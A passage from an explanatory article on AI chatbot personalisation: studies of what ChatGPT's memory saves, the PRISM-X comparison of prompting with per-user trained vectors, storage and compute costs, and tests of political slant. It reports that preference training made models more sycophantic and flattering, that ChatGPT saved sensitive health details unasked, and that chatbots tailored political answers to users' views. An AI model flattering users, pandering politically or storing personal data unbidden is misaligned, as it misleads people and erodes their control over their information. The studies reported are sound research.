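OpenAI's example of following preferences shows how the last of these could happen. Without memory, ChatGPT's plan for three days in Singapore includes dinner at a hall with more than 80 food stalls, a walk through Chinatown and an evening in Little India. With memory, it builds the plan around wildlife, photography and restaurants that take reservations. It says the food halls are worth visiting but ranks them last of five suggestions, because this user dislikes cramped seating. The second plan may well suit the user better, but a first-time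 visitor might still want to try the city's best-known food, and a score for following preferences can't measure the loss of missing it.

### What 2,050 saved memories contained

OpenAI's scores also show little about what ChatGPT stores about real people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines this using records obtained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and these users requested their histories and donated them. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The files recorded each use of the bio tool and the message that came before it. They contained 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

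They then searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a request, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent without being asked. The trigger words they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. A larger study suggests that the language gap made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and found no request behind 95 per cent of the entries.

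Neither study asked people whether they objected. OpenAI's documentation warned that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and the app could display a notice when it did, but Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that the notice didn't always appear. So people may have consented to the feature as a whole, but they seldom asked for a particular entry to be saved.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, the OpenAI model many participants had talked to, to label the entries. It labelled 28 per cent of them as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition, most often names. That definition covers any information about an identifiable person, so even a note about someone's favourite food could qualify if it is stored in an account under their name. The 28 per cent is therefore better understood as the share of entries with plainly identifying details, such as a name, an address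 or facts about someone's work and social background.

The more sensitive entries are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. According to *Your year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet 151 entries, or 7 per cent, fell into the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, and most of these concerned health. Only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so at least 67 of the 151 did not. The exact numbers are uncertain because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels for personal data only 74 per cent of the time on average.

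Zaman and Hoque report a much higher share, with health disclosures in 41 per cent of entries. Most of these were details such as age, sex or occupation, which they count as health disclosures when someone gives them as background to a medical question. They also gave 82 per cent of all entries the lowest risk score, which they reserve for text with no personal health data. The two figures can't both be right, and 41 per cent is probably too high.

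Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52 per cent of entries. Some were intimate, such as notes that a person feared failure when making major career decisions, or felt lonely despite having friends and family. But the category covers any desire, intention, emotion, belief, perception or knowledge, so it also includes a note that someone had just learned what a Gantt chart was. Desires appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries and emotions in 14 per cent. ChatGPT mostly saved people's goals and preferences, which last longer than moods and are more useful in later conversations.

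### How accurate the entries were

Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy. If Ruth wrote "my brother runs a shop" and ChatGPT saved "User runs a shop", three of the four words would match and the memory would be false.

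The history in this comparison also included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so an error in one entry could count as support for the next. The overlap with only the user's own messages in the same conversation was 63 per cent.

In a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, and found that most did. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 per cent of the time.

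An entry can also be accurate when it is written but misleading later. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting descriptions of the person. In one example, whose details they altered to protect the user, the memory recorded a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. Such a note doesn't record when the cough stopped. Dreaming should help, since one of its aims is to keep memory current.

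Both studies used data from before the 2026 system and examined only what the bio tool saved, so neither measured the hidden summary of 2025. One experiment by Dash and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a system that reads every conversation might store. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them both on messages from which ChatGPT had saved something and on messages from which it had saved nothing. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35, and the share with psychological information from 52 to between 55 and 59. These models only approximate ChatGPT, and dreaming may select differently. Repeating the original study could be difficult because, according to Zaman and Hoque, the files users can export no longer seem to contain memory entries.

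### Who controls the profile

OpenAI responds to such concerns by saying that users are in control, a phrase it has used since 2024. The 2026 system gives them more controls than the previous version. Besides the memory summary, a feature called Sources can list the past chats, files or emails that contributed to a particular answer, and users can mark a source as irrelevant. They can also start a temporary chat without personalisation, or switch memory off. OpenAI also argues that the old list depended on people maintaining it by hand. If few people did, automatic updating could produce a more accurate profile than manual control.

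The controls have gaps, most of which OpenAI acknowledges on its help page. Neither the summary nor Sources is complete. Suppose Colin wants ChatGPT to stop using his opinion of taxes. If he chooses "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT mentions it less often, but the source stays in place. To remove it, he has to delete it from the summary and any saved memories, delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones, and deal with any files or connected applications that contain it. If he switches memory off but keeps his chats, ChatGPT can rebuild the profile when he switches it back on. Whatever his settings, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. It may also train models on his chats and memories unless he turns that off in a separate setting.

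Inferences are the hardest part to check. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, from Tom's Guide, notes that a user can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact, whereas a wrong assumption may affect every later answer unnoticed. Its writer still left dreaming turned on for the convenience. Willison, who disliked losing control over his prompts, admitted that ChatGPT had chosen well what to include in his summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user who had treated the explicit list of saved memories as configuration instructions calls the change very disruptive.

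OpenAI is more cautious with medical customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare the new memory is off by default, and the company warns organisations not to enter protected health information while using it. Zaman and Hoque propose giving ordinary users a similar choice for each subject, so that someone could let ChatGPT remember their formatting preferences but not their illnesses. They also want ChatGPT to show each sensitive entry as it is saved, with an undo button.

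Dash and colleagues built a tool to prevent the entry from being created. It rewrites a message so that it no longer describes the user, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. On about 36 test messages, annotators found that 87 to 91 per cent of the rewritten versions still got a useful answer. The method suits general advice better than personal advice, which may depend on the details the tool removes.

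### Claude and Gemini

Other assistants have added similar memory features. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* explains that Claude extracts details such as a person's role and preferences after each chat and stores them in a running summary, which the user can view and manage. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts, while owners of company accounts decide whether to offer it. Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* reports that users can pause the feature and keep what it has stored, or delete everything. Zaman and Hoque say Claude relies mainly on files and instructions that users manage themselves, which no longer matches Anthropic's description.

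Google's Gemini also remembers past chats. Zaman and Hoque see a different privacy risk in Gemini. Because it connects with Google's other services, a question about health could end up alongside the user's calendar, email and stored files.

Profiles can also move between companies. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that users can give to another assistant to make it write out the information it has stored about them, which they can then load into Claude. Colin could change chatbots without describing himself again, but he would need to read the exported text first, since any wrong assumptions in it would be imported too.

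## Prompting against training: the PRISM-X experiment and the cost per user

ChatGPT's memory personalises responses by adding text to the prompt. A company could instead train a small set of numbers for each user. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have mostly tested them on old records, such as LaMP's, or with language models playing the users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with real people, using models tailored to them.

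### Four models and 530 returning participants

The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset from 2023. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated answers from 21 language models. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to talk with four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It had no information about the participant.
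- The prompted model had such information in its system prompt. Each participant was randomly given one of two sizes of Llama, with 8 or 70 billion weights, and one of two prompts. The short prompt (175 tokens on average) listed demographic details. The long one (581 tokens) added the person's own statement about AI and a summary that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 conversations and ratings.
- The pooled model was the 8-billion-weight Llama after further training on all the PRISM ratings together.
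- The per-user model had the same training plus a learned vector for each person.

Participants talked to all four models in each of four domains: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing. The first three domains came from the 2023 study, and the last was absent from the training data.

In each domain, participants wrote one opening message, saw four answers side by side and chose the best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100 on how much they liked it, how engaging it was and how likely it was to be personalised to them. They also gave the most they would pay, up to $10, for a hypothetical weekly subscription. The researchers recorded which model participants wrote to first and how much they wrote to each.

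### How the per-user vectors work

A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. A soft token is a vector of the same length that doesn't correspond to any word, because training sets its numbers directly. The per-user model places ten soft tokens in front of the prompt.

Ten soft tokens contain 40,960 numbers, far too many to learn from one person's ratings, of which PRISM has about 46 on average. Kirk and colleagues therefore trained ten sets of soft tokens, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀, that all users share. For each user *u*, the system learns only ten weights, which determine how to mix the sets:

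*e*(*u*) = *w*₁(*u*) *V*₁ + *w*₂(*u*) *V*₂ + … + *w*₁₀(*u*) *V*₁₀

If one set made answers blunter and another made them more detailed, Colin might have a high weight on the first and Ruth on the second. In practice, nobody can interpret the numbers this way.

The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, one that the person preferred (*y*⁺) and one that they rated lower (*y*⁻). The method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the numbers to reduce this loss:

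*L*(*u*) = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *u*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *u*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model during it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, which was 0.5, controls how far π can move from π₀. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, the loss falls to 0.41.

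The system calculates the loss with the person's own vector and again with a generic vector, and weights the two equally. The generic vector can then serve anyone who has not rated any answers. Both trained models had an adapter shared by all users, so "per-user" training here means learning ten numbers for each person, not a separate adapter.

### What people preferred

| | Generic | Prompted | Pooled | Per-user |
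|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best first answer | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Preference rating, difference from generic (0–100 scale) | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Engagement rating, difference from generic | 0 | −4.5 | +5.9 | +7.7 |
| Rating for seeming personalised, difference from generic | 0 | −3.9 | +5.5 | +7.0 |
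| Weekly payment, difference from generic | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |
| Length of first answer, in characters | 306 | 262 | 355 | 355 |

Both trained models beat prompting on all these measures, although the prompts used 38 times as many tokens on average as the ten soft tokens. The differences were moderate. In head-to-head comparisons, people ranked the per-user model above the prompted one 65 per cent of the time and above the generic one 59 per cent of the time.

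Most of the gain came from pooled training. The personal vectors added 1.5 points to the preference rating and 10 cents to the weekly payment. Participants ranked the per-user model above the pooled one 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap a good deal, and that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as in 2023, which would let the pooled model suit them without a personal vector.

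Participants rated both trained models above the other two in all four domains, although the pooled model was very slightly ahead of the per-user one when people could talk about anything. The researchers found no significant change in the trained models' advantage when people discussed their emotional wellbeing, but the estimate is imprecise. For the per-user model, it is compatible with an advantage up to 3.7 points smaller or 2.3 points larger than in the other domains. The experiment tested only short conversations, so it doesn't show whether the vectors would help with product recommendations or news headlines.

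Most of the poor result for prompting came from the larger Llama model. According to the paper's regression estimates, its prompted answers scored about 52, while those from the smaller Llama scored about 58, close to the generic model's 59. The experiment had no generic version of the larger model, so it can't show whether the profile or the model itself was responsible. The longer prompt did not do significantly better than the short one.

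Length also mattered, because every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a first answer by 1.57. All four models had an instruction to write around 50 words. Assuming six characters a word, the prompted answers averaged about 44 words and the trained models' answers about 59, so the trained models gained partly by exceeding the target. After adjustment for length, prompting was no longer significantly worse than the generic model in choices and rankings. The pooled model lost much of its advantage, but the per-user model kept a significant one.

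### What the training changed

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy, which the grading instructions defined as excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. They scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which meant presenting themselves as a friend and encouraging emotional connection. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity and slightly lower on willingness to take a clear position.

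People gave higher ratings to responses with more of the first three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a preference rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait suggests that specificity would account for roughly 2.2 points of the seven-point gap between the trained and untrained models, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so they don't prove that sycophancy caused the higher ratings. But they fit the usual explanation of sycophancy, that raters reward agreement and training then reinforces it.

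These scores combine the pooled and per-user models, so they don't show whether the personal vectors made sycophancy worse. Training on what people liked increased it even without personalisation. The conversations also lasted only minutes, and a trait that people rate higher after two minutes may be unwelcome, or harmful, after months of use.

In a survey at the end of the experiment, participants preferred methods that let them state or show what they wanted. On a 0–100 scale of acceptability, written instructions scored about 76 and ratings of answers 73. Use of the full chat history, the main source of ChatGPT's current memory, scored 64. Inferred psychological traits scored 50, and facial expressions or eye movements 36. Participants found chat history useful but gave it lower marks for comfort and control.

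### How far the result extends

Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models with prompts they had not optimised, and that prompting probably works better with leading models. The prompted models received the same profile for every request, whereas current memory systems select details relevant to each request. A leading model may also be better at ignoring an irrelevant profile.

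The preference data has its own limits. Participants in 2023 rated that year's models, whose answers had to stay under 50 words. Only 5 per cent of the returning group used a language model daily then, compared with 32 per cent by 2025. Although 92 per cent of them agreed that their old description of a good AI still applied, their taste in actual answers may have changed more. The sample was mostly white and Western.

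Only the trained models learned from thousands of ratings by other people, and the experiment didn't include a pooled model with a profile in its prompt. That combination is closer to what AI companies do, since they train on many people's preferences and then add memory. The experiment shows that pooled training helped these models more than a profile did, but not whether adding a profile to the pooled model would have helped as much as adding the vectors, which gained only 1.5 points.

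### The same experiment with simulated users

Human tests on this scale are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the participants with a language model. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, self-description and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and then ranked the models, while in the other it held its own conversations before ranking them. The researchers compared the simulated rankings with 1,855 sets of rankings from 497 people.

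The simulation reproduced the overall result. Its estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with those from the human rankings at 0.99 when GPT-4o read human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own, although the first version put the pooled model slightly ahead of the per-user one. This was a fairly easy test, because there were only four models to compare and a clear gap between the trained and untrained pairs.

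Individual judgements were much less accurate. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time from the human conversations and 32 per cent from its own, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but the favourite implied by their ratings matched their explicit ranking 69 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ:

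τ = (*C* − *D*) / 6

Four models form six pairs. *C* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Random rankings average 0 and identical ones score 1. The simulations scored 0.22 and 0.11, so they agreed with the person on about 61 and 56 per cent of pairs. People's own ratings scored 0.57 against their own rankings, which is agreement on about 79 per cent of pairs.

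Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. The software shuffled the models, so each position should have won a quarter of the time. When humans chose, each position won between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 45 per cent of the time and the model listed last only 7 per cent. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the four models, which helps explain how the overall ranking could be right when so many individual rankings were wrong.

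The simulated users also favoured general debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, immigration to Britain, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Simulated messages were long and polished, and often repeated details from the profile. They were also more sycophantic, scoring 3.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.2 for human messages.

The models being tested tended to become more sycophantic in their next answer when a real person did, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up between a model and a real user. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and the role-play was simple, so newer simulators may do better. The weakness is serious for personalisation, which aims to suit a particular person, because the simulation was poor at predicting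 what that person would prefer.

### The bill for 100 million users

PRISM-X measured the extra tokens but not the whole cost of either method. Suppose a company serves 100 million people with Llama 3.1 8B, and each sends ten requests a day.

A 1,000-token profile takes up about 4 kilobytes as text, so all the profiles together need 400 gigabytes, which would fit on a single disk. But the model has to process the profile with every request. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model took 0.108 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt on an A800 processor. At that rate, a billion requests a day would take about 108 million processor-seconds, or 1,250 of these chips running nonstop. Newer chips would reduce the number, and a larger model would increase it. Writing the profiles is an extra cost, which OpenAI cut to a fifth for free users.

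An adapter has the opposite pattern. In the common method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), developers leave a weight matrix *W* fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, *W* + *BA*. If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The pair contains *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers, where *r* is the rank. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a value matrix of 1,024 by 4,096. For a rank-8 adapter on these two matrices:

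- query: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536
- value: 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960
- total: 32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, this is 6.8 megabytes for each user and 680 terabytes for all of them. Cao and colleagues use a higher count, about 4.2 million numbers. A large company can afford this much storage, but each user's adapter has to be in the processor's memory when that user writes. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a soft prefix, which lets the operator switch users without loading new weights.

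A learned vector takes the least storage. The ten weights in PRISM-X take 20 bytes per person at 16 bits each, or 2 gigabytes for 100 million people, and the shared sets add less than a megabyte. TAP-PER, a system by Cao and colleagues, learns eight full soft tokens for each user, or about 32,000 numbers in total.

| Method | Stored per user | Stored for 100 million | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
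| Profile of 1,000 tokens | 4 KB | 400 GB | Process 1,000 tokens |
| Rank-8 adapter | 6.8 MB | 680 TB | Load and apply the adapter |
| Ten weights, as in PRISM-X | 20 bytes | 2 GB | Mix the sets and process 10 soft tokens |
| Eight soft tokens, as in TAP-PER | 66 KB | 6.6 TB | Process 8 soft tokens |
| Saved calculations for the profile | 131 MB | 13,000 TB | Load them, then process only the new text |

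The table leaves out TAP-PER's cache of each user's past records. A cache of 500 records takes 4.1 megabytes per user, or 410 terabytes in total, much more than the soft tokens.

The last row describes prompt caching. While processing a prompt, the model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer, and the software can save them for later. In Llama 3.1 8B they take up 131 kilobytes per token, so a 4-kilobyte text profile produces 131 megabytes of saved calculations. Storing these permanently for every user would take 19 times as much space as the adapters, so it is more practical to keep them only for the length of a conversation. If the cache served seven requests out of ten, the number of processors needed would fall from 1,250 to about 375.

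A cached calculation can be reused only if everything before it in the prompt is unchanged. The operator should therefore put the shared instructions first, the profile next and the conversation last. Retrieval reduces the saving because it selects different records for each request, so the model has to process those records and everything after them each time.

The computing needed for training depends on how long each adapter takes. At one minute of processor time per user, a single round for 100 million people would take 1.7 million processor-hours. In that minute, the processor could process one user's profile about 555 times. Someone who sends ten requests a day would reach that number in eight weeks, and someone who sends three a week would need more than three and a half years. If the adapter needs updating before then, the profile uses less computing. Caching the profile would lengthen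 both periods.

### Changes, deletions and new users

Suppose Colin gives up plumbing for an office job. The software can update a text profile by replacing one sentence. But an adapter trained on years of messages about plumbing needs new examples, and until it has enough, its answers may still reflect his old trade.

Learned vectors are easier to update than adapters, but they also need data. Cao and colleagues fed new records to TAP-PER in five batches. Updating both the user's vector and the shared parts scored within about a point of full retraining. Updating only the vector worked steadily for scholarly titles, where each author had plenty of records, but less well for film tags, where each batch held only a few.

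Information is easiest to delete from text, although a fact can survive in several places, as the previous section showed with ChatGPT. A company can erase a whole adapter or vector just as easily, but it can't remove only Colin's opinion of taxes, because no particular number contains it. It would have to train the adapter or vector again without the relevant records. The shared weights may also retain a trace of his data. Cao and colleagues recommend treating vectors and cached records as sensitive data, encrypting them and limiting how long the company keeps them.

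One sentence of description is enough to start a new user's profile. PRISM-X's model can fall back on its generic vector, which gives everyone the same starting point. TAP-PER can draw on a newcomer's past records through its shared parts, but a person without records gets an unpersonalised answer.

Many businesses build products on closed models, which they can reach only by sending text to the provider. They can't insert a soft token or attach an adapter unless the provider offers a way to do so, but a profile in the prompt works immediately. The profile also works with the next model, whereas vectors and adapters fit one particular set of weights. As an exception, *Personality Latents* (2026) describes a vector that several models share, each through its own adapter.

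### Between a profile and an adapter

Several methods try to keep the low running cost of a trained vector without training anything for each person. In Persona-Plug, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, tested on LaMP, a small encoder turns every item in the user's record into a vector *h*ᵢ and the request into a vector *q*. It then gives each item a weight:

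*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*h*ₖ)

Items that resemble the request get higher weights, and the weights add up to 1. The software converts the item vectors to the format the language model uses, takes their weighted sum, and places the result in front of the request as one soft token. Persona-Plug therefore uses all the film reviews in different amounts, whereas retrieval would keep four and discard the rest. All users share the same encoder and converter, and the language model's parameters don't change.

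With FlanT5-XXL, Persona-Plug chose the right film tag 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 43.0 for the best retrieval method and 35.9 without personal information. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as citations (70.0 per cent against 67.2). Part of the improvement may come from training on the task, because Persona-Plug was trained on examples from all users and the language model in the retrieval tests was not.

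Training this system took about 100 processor-hours and 150 gigabytes of storage. Liu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that trained a separate adapter for each LaMP user, which took 10,000 hours and 18 terabytes and barely improved on the model without personalisation. They attribute this to short records. Because the weights depend on the request, the method still needs extra computation each time it is used. *ComMer* (2025) objects that the system can't calculate the user's vector in advance and so needs extra computing and storage.

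*Embedding-to-Prefix* avoids this problem by starting from a vector that already exists. A music service's recommender, for example, may hold a list of numbers that describes each listener's taste and changes as they listen. A small trained layer converts this list into one soft token for a language model with fixed weights. In live use, the method raised engagement with music recommendations by 12.9 per cent, though that doesn't prove it served people better. The method suits a company that has such vectors, but a chatbot could learn little from a music service's numbers about how Ruth wants an article explained.

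A hypernetwork is a neural network that produces the weights for another one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, used one to turn a profile into an adapter. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, combines a summary of the user with a few retrieved records and encodes the text as a vector *e*(*u*). For each matrix that needs adapting, the hypernetwork *f* calculates the two thin matrices:

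(*A*, *B*) = *f*(*e*(*u*), type of matrix, layer)

During training, the system applies the new adapter to the language model, measures how well the model predicts the user's later writing, and adjusts *f*. Afterwards it can produce an adapter for a user it wasn't trained on. Tan and colleagues report that this is 33 times as fast as training one. The company could also store the 4-kilobyte profile and generate the 6.8-megabyte adapter only when the user writes.

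On LaMP and LongLaMP, generated adapters averaged 58.0 per cent accuracy on the tasks with a fixed set of answers. Putting the user's full history in the prompt gave 57.5, individually trained adapters 56.8, and a summary in the prompt 56.5. The methods differed little in accuracy but more in speed. An average request took 40 milliseconds with a generated adapter, 67 with a summary and 462 with the full history.

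The advantage was less reliable for users unlike those in the training data. For them, prompting with a summary scored 60.0 per cent on citations and the generated adapter 57.6, but on film tags the adapter led by 54.3 to 46.4. Making the training users more varied helped more than adding more of them. A hypernetwork may therefore serve people poorly if few others resemble them, whereas a profile can describe an unusual person in ordinary words.

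Other designs store even less for each user. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses one series of soft tokens for everyone and gives each user a set of numbers that make each token stronger or weaker. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* also discusses models with several specialised modules, in which software sends each user's request to a suitable module. This approach needs no stored weights for individual users, but it sorts people into a limited number of types.

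### When prompting scales better

Adapter storage grows with the number of users, while the cost of prompting grows with the number of requests and the length of the profile. Prompting therefore suits a service with many occasional users. It also suits facts that change, such as Colin's job, and is the practical choice for a company that rents a closed model or whose users need to read and correct the information about them.

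Prompting can also cover new subjects without further training. TAP-PER beat prompting on all six LaMP tasks it was tested on, raising film-tag accuracy from 59.8 per cent with the best retrieval setting to 75.1 per cent. But Cao and colleagues had to train a separate version for each task, a drawback the older recommenders shared.

Prompting scales worse when the same people make many requests and the relevant information is long and stable. An email assistant that drafts 50 messages a day in one person's style would process the same examples 50 times. A learned vector would need much less processing, and it might capture habits that a summary misses. Avoiding long prompts helps small models on phones for a similar reason. For these uses, a vector or a generated adapter looks more promising than training an adapter for every person, which gave inconsistent results. In Tan and colleagues'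 tests, trained adapters were the best method for sorting news and predicting product ratings, but worse than no personalisation on tweets.

A company can combine methods. Adding just the most relevant record to Persona-Plug's prompt improved its results on five of six LaMP tasks, because the vector conveys general habits and the record supplies a specific example. Pooled training is even easier to combine with prompting, because it costs the same for a thousand users as for 100 million. In PRISM-X, pooled training produced most of the benefit but also more sycophancy, so a company using it would need to check for agreement that people like but that doesn't help them.

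## Political slant: from a party label to an audit of real accounts

PRISM-X recorded which answers people liked, but people may like a slanted answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested for political slant directly by giving a chatbot information about a user's views, asking it political questions and checking whether its answers lean towards those views. The early tests used invented users, but the most recent one used the ChatGPT accounts of real voters in the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026.

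### A party label in the system prompt

*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model directly. The system prompt gave one fact about the user, such as "The user is a Republican". Lazovich then asked the model to "Tell me about" one of 9 presidential candidates, 101 senators or 39 media outlets. Lazovich sent each request 100 times for a Democrat and 100 times for a Republican, which produced almost 30,000 answers.

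A small language model then gave each answer a sentiment score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Almost all the presidential candidates scored higher on average when the user belonged to their party, and senators showed the same pattern. Right-leaning media outlets scored clearly higher for Republican users. Left-leaning outlets scored only somewhat higher for Democrats, and outlets in the centre scored about the same for both.

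In another test, Lazovich replaced the party with one of five labels from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Scores fell as the senator's or outlet's politics got further from the user's, and they fell more steeply when the senator or outlet was to the user's right. GPT-3.5 was not instructed to tailor its answers, but the label was its only information about the user and appeared in the part of the prompt that operators use for instructions. That made the label a stronger cue than one line in a long profile would be.

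The answers also differed in the facts they included. The most positive answer about Donald Trump, written for a Republican, mentioned his focus on immigration, trade and tax reform but not his two impeachments. The least positive, written for a Democrat, mentioned the impeachments and said he frequently made false statements. Lazovich chose these two answers for their extreme scores, so they show that such an omission can happen but not how often it did.

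The sentiment scores can't settle that either. As Lazovich acknowledges, the scoring model was trained to sort text into positive and negative, with no neutral category. A sentence about an impeachment sounds negative even when it is accurate and relevant, so an answer can score low because it is hostile or because it is complete. The scores of 0.999 and 0.004 for the two Trump answers mostly reflect how confidently the model classified each one, not how favourable the text was.

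The party test also didn't include GPT-3.5's answers to users with no party label, so it can't show whether one label or both changed the answers. If Republicans got a warmer description of a Republican senator than Democrats did, the Republican label might have made the description warmer, the Democratic label might have made it cooler, or both.

### Politics inferred from four opinions

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support, but many mention opinions from which a model could guess it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this in ChatGPT itself, using GPT-4o. They invented a Republican and a Democratic persona, each with four opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They gave ChatGPT these opinions either through its memory or through custom instructions, a box where users can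 describe themselves. For comparison, they used an account with neither.

ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when the researchers repeated the Democratic persona's statements up to ten times, and began to save them only after a longer discussion of abortion. When the Republican persona sent 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 about worries over vaccination, ChatGPT gave counterarguments but saved nothing, so the researchers told it to remember both opinions. This suggests that GPT-4o stored some political opinions more readily than others, but the evidence is weak because there was only one account for each persona.

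They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The personas made little difference to the answers about recent scientific developments or the effects of climate change. They mattered more when ChatGPT had to choose what to include. Asked for three ways to improve the world, it suggested church programmes, lighter regulation and secure borders to the Republican persona with custom instructions. The Democratic persona's list was education for girls and marginalised communities, action on climate change, and human rights. Each list might look reasonable to its recipient, and ChatGPT didn't mention in either case that another user would have got different priorities.

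Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how much the answers' wording overlapped, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. Depending on the method, the average similarity to answers from the account without a persona was 0.31 or 0.32 for the Democratic persona and 0.25 or 0.26 for the Republican persona. The researchers connect this difference with earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left.

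The similarity measure is too crude to support many conclusions. The Republican persona's answers with memory had a similarity of only 0.23 to its answers with custom instructions, slightly lower than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers produced by the same method. The researchers asked most questions only once in each setting, so the results don't show how much two answers would have differed by chance. The differences in content, such as the border policies, are more convincing than the word counts, but some of these differences could also change if someone asked the questions again.

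*AI Pandering* (2026) found much stronger effects in longer conversations. Language models played users with various political views, who talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The effect was strongest for extreme personas. But the simulated users revealed their views during the conversation, so the result is better evidence of how chatbots react to what someone has just written than of how they use stored profiles. PRISM-X also found that simulated users write differently from real ones.

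### Testing the model and testing the product

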